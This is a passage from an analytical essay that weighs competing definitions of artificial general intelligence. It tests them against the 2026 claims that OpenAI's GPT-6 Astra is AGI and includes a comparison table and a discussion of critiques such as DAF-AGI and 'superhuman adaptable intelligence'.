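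The disagreement is smaller if we distinguish a system's final aims from the intermediate goals it adopts to reach them. A safety officer whose employer wants fewer accidents may decide that one machine needs a guard and that the night shift needs training. Nobody would call the officer less intelligent because the employer chose the final aim. In ARC-AGI-3, nobody tells the player how to win, so Astra had to work out intermediate goals for itself.

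Requiring a system to choose its final aims would also have the odd result that GPT-6 Astra would qualify less as an AGI the better it was trained to stay within what the user intended. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's research vice president Amelia Glaese said the company had taken care to teach Astra to do this.

### General intelligence without a single agent

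In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that general AI could take the form of "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of AI services that each do a limited task. Some of these services would develop new ones. Together they could do as wide a range of work as a single general agent, without any one agent pursuing its own goals across all of it.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that developers build the strongest specialist AI systems they can for science and medicine and, where necessary, combine them through carefully engineered coordination.

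In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra translated it into a form that a computer can check and verified it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that abilities several systems show together are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

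Most definitions could apply to a collection of programs. Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, applies to anything with a policy, including a program that sends each request to a suitable service. The difficulty is deciding what belongs to the collection. If a company owns 500 specialist programs and an employee chooses which to use for each job, much of the range of tasks they can complete depends on the employee. If software chooses and combines the programs, and commissions a new one when none is suitable, the collection has that range without the employee. A workable rule would require the collection to accept an unforeseen task and complete it without a person selecting the programs.

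A definition that requires autonomy or motives, as Bennett's does, would be harder for a collection of services to meet. But such a collection can still form an agent. In the actor-critic system that Kenton and colleagues analysed, the actor and critic together sought reward, although neither did so by itself.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In the Stratechery interview, he said the AGI era had begun but left open whether the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote "AGI has arrived" on September 6.

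Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's campus in Texas. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and expects to sell it many more chips. Nvidia's financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence from someone else, though Huang may still be right.

The AGI Society found that neither executive had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web associates Brockman's claim with a phrase OpenAI has used, "systems generally smarter than humans", but this phrase doesn't set a threshold either. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks which humans the phrase refers to, what the systems must be smarter at, and what tools and memory they may use.

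The AGI Society compared Astra with tests researchers had already proposed. For some, including Turing's imitation game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. In the imitation game, a machine tries to pass as a person in a text conversation. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that judges in a 2025 study took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

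The table applies the definitions from earlier sections to GPT-6 Astra, using results that the AGI Society collected. These include results on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system operates a computer. GDPval, the benchmark of professional work products, would help in judging the charter's definition, but EconoTimes reported on October 28 that OpenAI had given no GDPval result for Astra.

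| Definition | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | Evidence | Untested or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | No verdict possible, because there is no pass mark | It learned many unfamiliar games | Its average reward on environments from a chosen reference machine |
| ARC Prize's human-like efficiency at learning any skill | Met for one class of games | It used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels | Open-ended skills, and the effect of training on similar games |
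| Wang's adaptation with limited resources | Not shown | It adapted during games, at about $315 a game | Real-time work with interruptions and fixed resources |
| Bennett's artificial scientist | Not shown | It helped improve a result on gaps between prime numbers | Choosing what to investigate and running the experiments |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Open | GPT-5, a year older, scored 57%, with 0 for storing memories | Astra's own score, especially for memory |
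| "Competent" in *Levels of AGI* | Plausible but not shown | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | Comparison with skilled adults on most tasks |
| DeepMind's 2026 profile | No verdict yet | The published profiles are hypothetical | All ten faculties, against a broad human sample |
| OpenAI's charter | Open | Strong results in mathematics and computer use | The share of paid work it does better than people |
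| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Open | It learned new games and formalised a difficult proof | Most of the other tasks, and the judges' decision |

Astra does not clearly meet any of these definitions. Its strongest result, on ARC-AGI-3, covers a narrow class of skills, and the broadest definitions require comparisons with people that the published results do not include. For most of the definitions, it is unknown whether Astra qualifies because the necessary tests are missing.

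The consultancy Forrester does classify Astra as AGI, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It had published its criteria in August 2025, so it did not choose them to suit Astra. Its definition requires a system to learn, collaborate and build tools. Forrester judges that Astra builds tools well, barely passes on learning because it does not retain what it learns after a run ends, and is weakest at collaboration. However, the first of Forrester's four stages, "competent AGI", requires only effective work in a specific domain under close supervision, which is much less than most of the definitions in the table require.

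Newer results, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in November, strengthen the case for calling newer systems AGI, but not the model Brockman and Huang were talking about. Models from Anthropic and Google came close to a perfect score the same month, so anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of that benchmark should call them AGIs too.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales predicted in Information Age that people would discover trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Loading a dishwasher is a good candidate, since the language models in the humanoid tests almost always failed at it. This failure would not count under definitions that cover only cognitive work.

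### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen and colleagues made their case seven months before Astra's release. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They argue that such a system need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or surpass human intelligence, because no individual person meets all those standards.

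They look for evidence at three levels. The first is basic literacy and conversation. The second includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They conclude that leading models have reached the first two levels and point out that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

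Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that success at individual and often well-known tasks is not the same as general intelligence. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the more fundamental objection that a large enough look-up table could in principle give the right response to any typed input, but only the people who wrote it would be intelligent.

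The look-up table shows that good answers alone do not prove intelligence. The example is a weaker objection to Astra, because Astra learned the rules of private games that its developers had not seen. Chollet's measure gives the table a low score because it counts the table's contents as prior knowledge. Chen and colleagues cannot use this reply so easily, since they deny that efficient learning is essential to intelligence. They argue that a chess master who needed ten years to become good plays just as well as one who needed one year.

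A better reply uses their own definition. Daniel Story observes that they start from what humans can do but dismiss the demand for a body as bias towards humans, although controlling a body is arguably something human minds do. They could limit the definition to tasks that do not require a body. But "almost all" of those tasks would still include keeping track of a project for months and learning from colleagues, and there is much less evidence about these abilities than about performance in exams and olympiads.

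### Whether to drop AGI as a goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that researchers should stop aiming for AGI. It describes six "traps" that it says the term makes worse. For example, people who use the same word may wrongly assume they share a goal, and incentives or luck may lead a field to adopt goals with little merit. Another trap is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals and involving more communities and academic disciplines in choosing them.

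They consider the reply that better definitions would solve these problems, and agree that *Levels of AGI* makes some progress by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. But they argue that much of AGI's appeal is that it gives the field a single goal, which conflicts with having many specific ones. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype however carefully someone defines them. If the field wants one overall goal, they suggest benefiting people.

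The goal of benefiting people is no more precise than AGI until someone says which people and how. A stronger reply to the paper is that researchers who stop using AGI as a goal still need a definition to check other people's claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but the company's president, Brockman, still used it to launch a product. Critics could say that Brockman and Huang had set no standard, but could not judge whether Astra was AGI without a standard of their own.

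The history of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft supports the paper's case for specific goals. The companies had tied Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI, but in 2026 they announced terms that instead used fixed dates, which are much easier to verify.

### Whether human-like generality is the right target

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, want to replace the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". This is AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

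They argue that people are specialists who seem general only because they do not notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen is extraordinarily good at chess by human standards, but programs on ordinary computers now beat him easily. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. They argue that a system that divides its resources among many tasks will usually lose to one that concentrates on a few. They would therefore use separate AIs to predict how proteins fold and to do laundry.

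Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but considers brains extremely general because in principle they can learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

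Both sides may be right, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn with enough resources and Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what people can learn in practice. But the no free lunch theorem is weak evidence about useful AI, because it gives equal weight to all possible problems, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about have much in common, so practice at one can help with another. In a recent example from robotics, Playground's index ranks two general language models above every system designed specifically for robots. Specialised systems can still do better in some fields, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins.

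The replacement that Goldfeder and colleagues propose includes "any task humans can do," which is still as broad as most definitions of AGI, and they leave open how to decide which other tasks are useful. But it doesn't require a system to have every skill at once, and the speed of learning is easier to measure than a complete list of skills. Their proposal is therefore better understood as a more ambitious version of Chollet's definition than as an alternative to generality.

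### Grading the definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues also judge existing definitions by whether they are feasible, consistent and measurable, and find that all of them fail. Their table lists the sentence from OpenAI's charter twice. They fail it as inconsistent when they attribute it to *Levels of AGI*, and as impossible to assess when they attribute it to OpenAI. They explain that they name only one fault per entry, so the two grades don't contradict each other, but the difference shows that a definition's grade depends heavily on which fault the grader chooses to emphasise.

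*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a more systematic method, called DAF-AGI. It uses five criteria to score how suitable each definition is for settling public claims. The next step is to determine who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise it.

The paper tests the method on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or efficient learning. The paper could not judge the claim under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The best competition entry on ARC's private puzzles in 2025 scored 24 percent, so Astra's results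 would strengthen the case for the claim under definitions based on efficient learning, but would not settle it.

The same questions quickly show that the September claims are weak. Both men had a commercial interest, and neither named a definition that an outsider could use to certify the result. ARC Prize, which had tested Astra independently, declined to call it AGI.

The main objection to DAF-AGI is that its criteria also reflect someone's values, which the paper concedes. One person selected the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, so nobody yet knows whether other graders would agree. Several people could test this by scoring the same definitions separately and comparing results. Even if they agreed, a definition suitable for settling disputes might still measure the wrong thing. For example, auditors could easily have checked whether OpenAI's systems could generate $100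 billion in profits, but the answer would have revealed little about the range of those systems' abilities.
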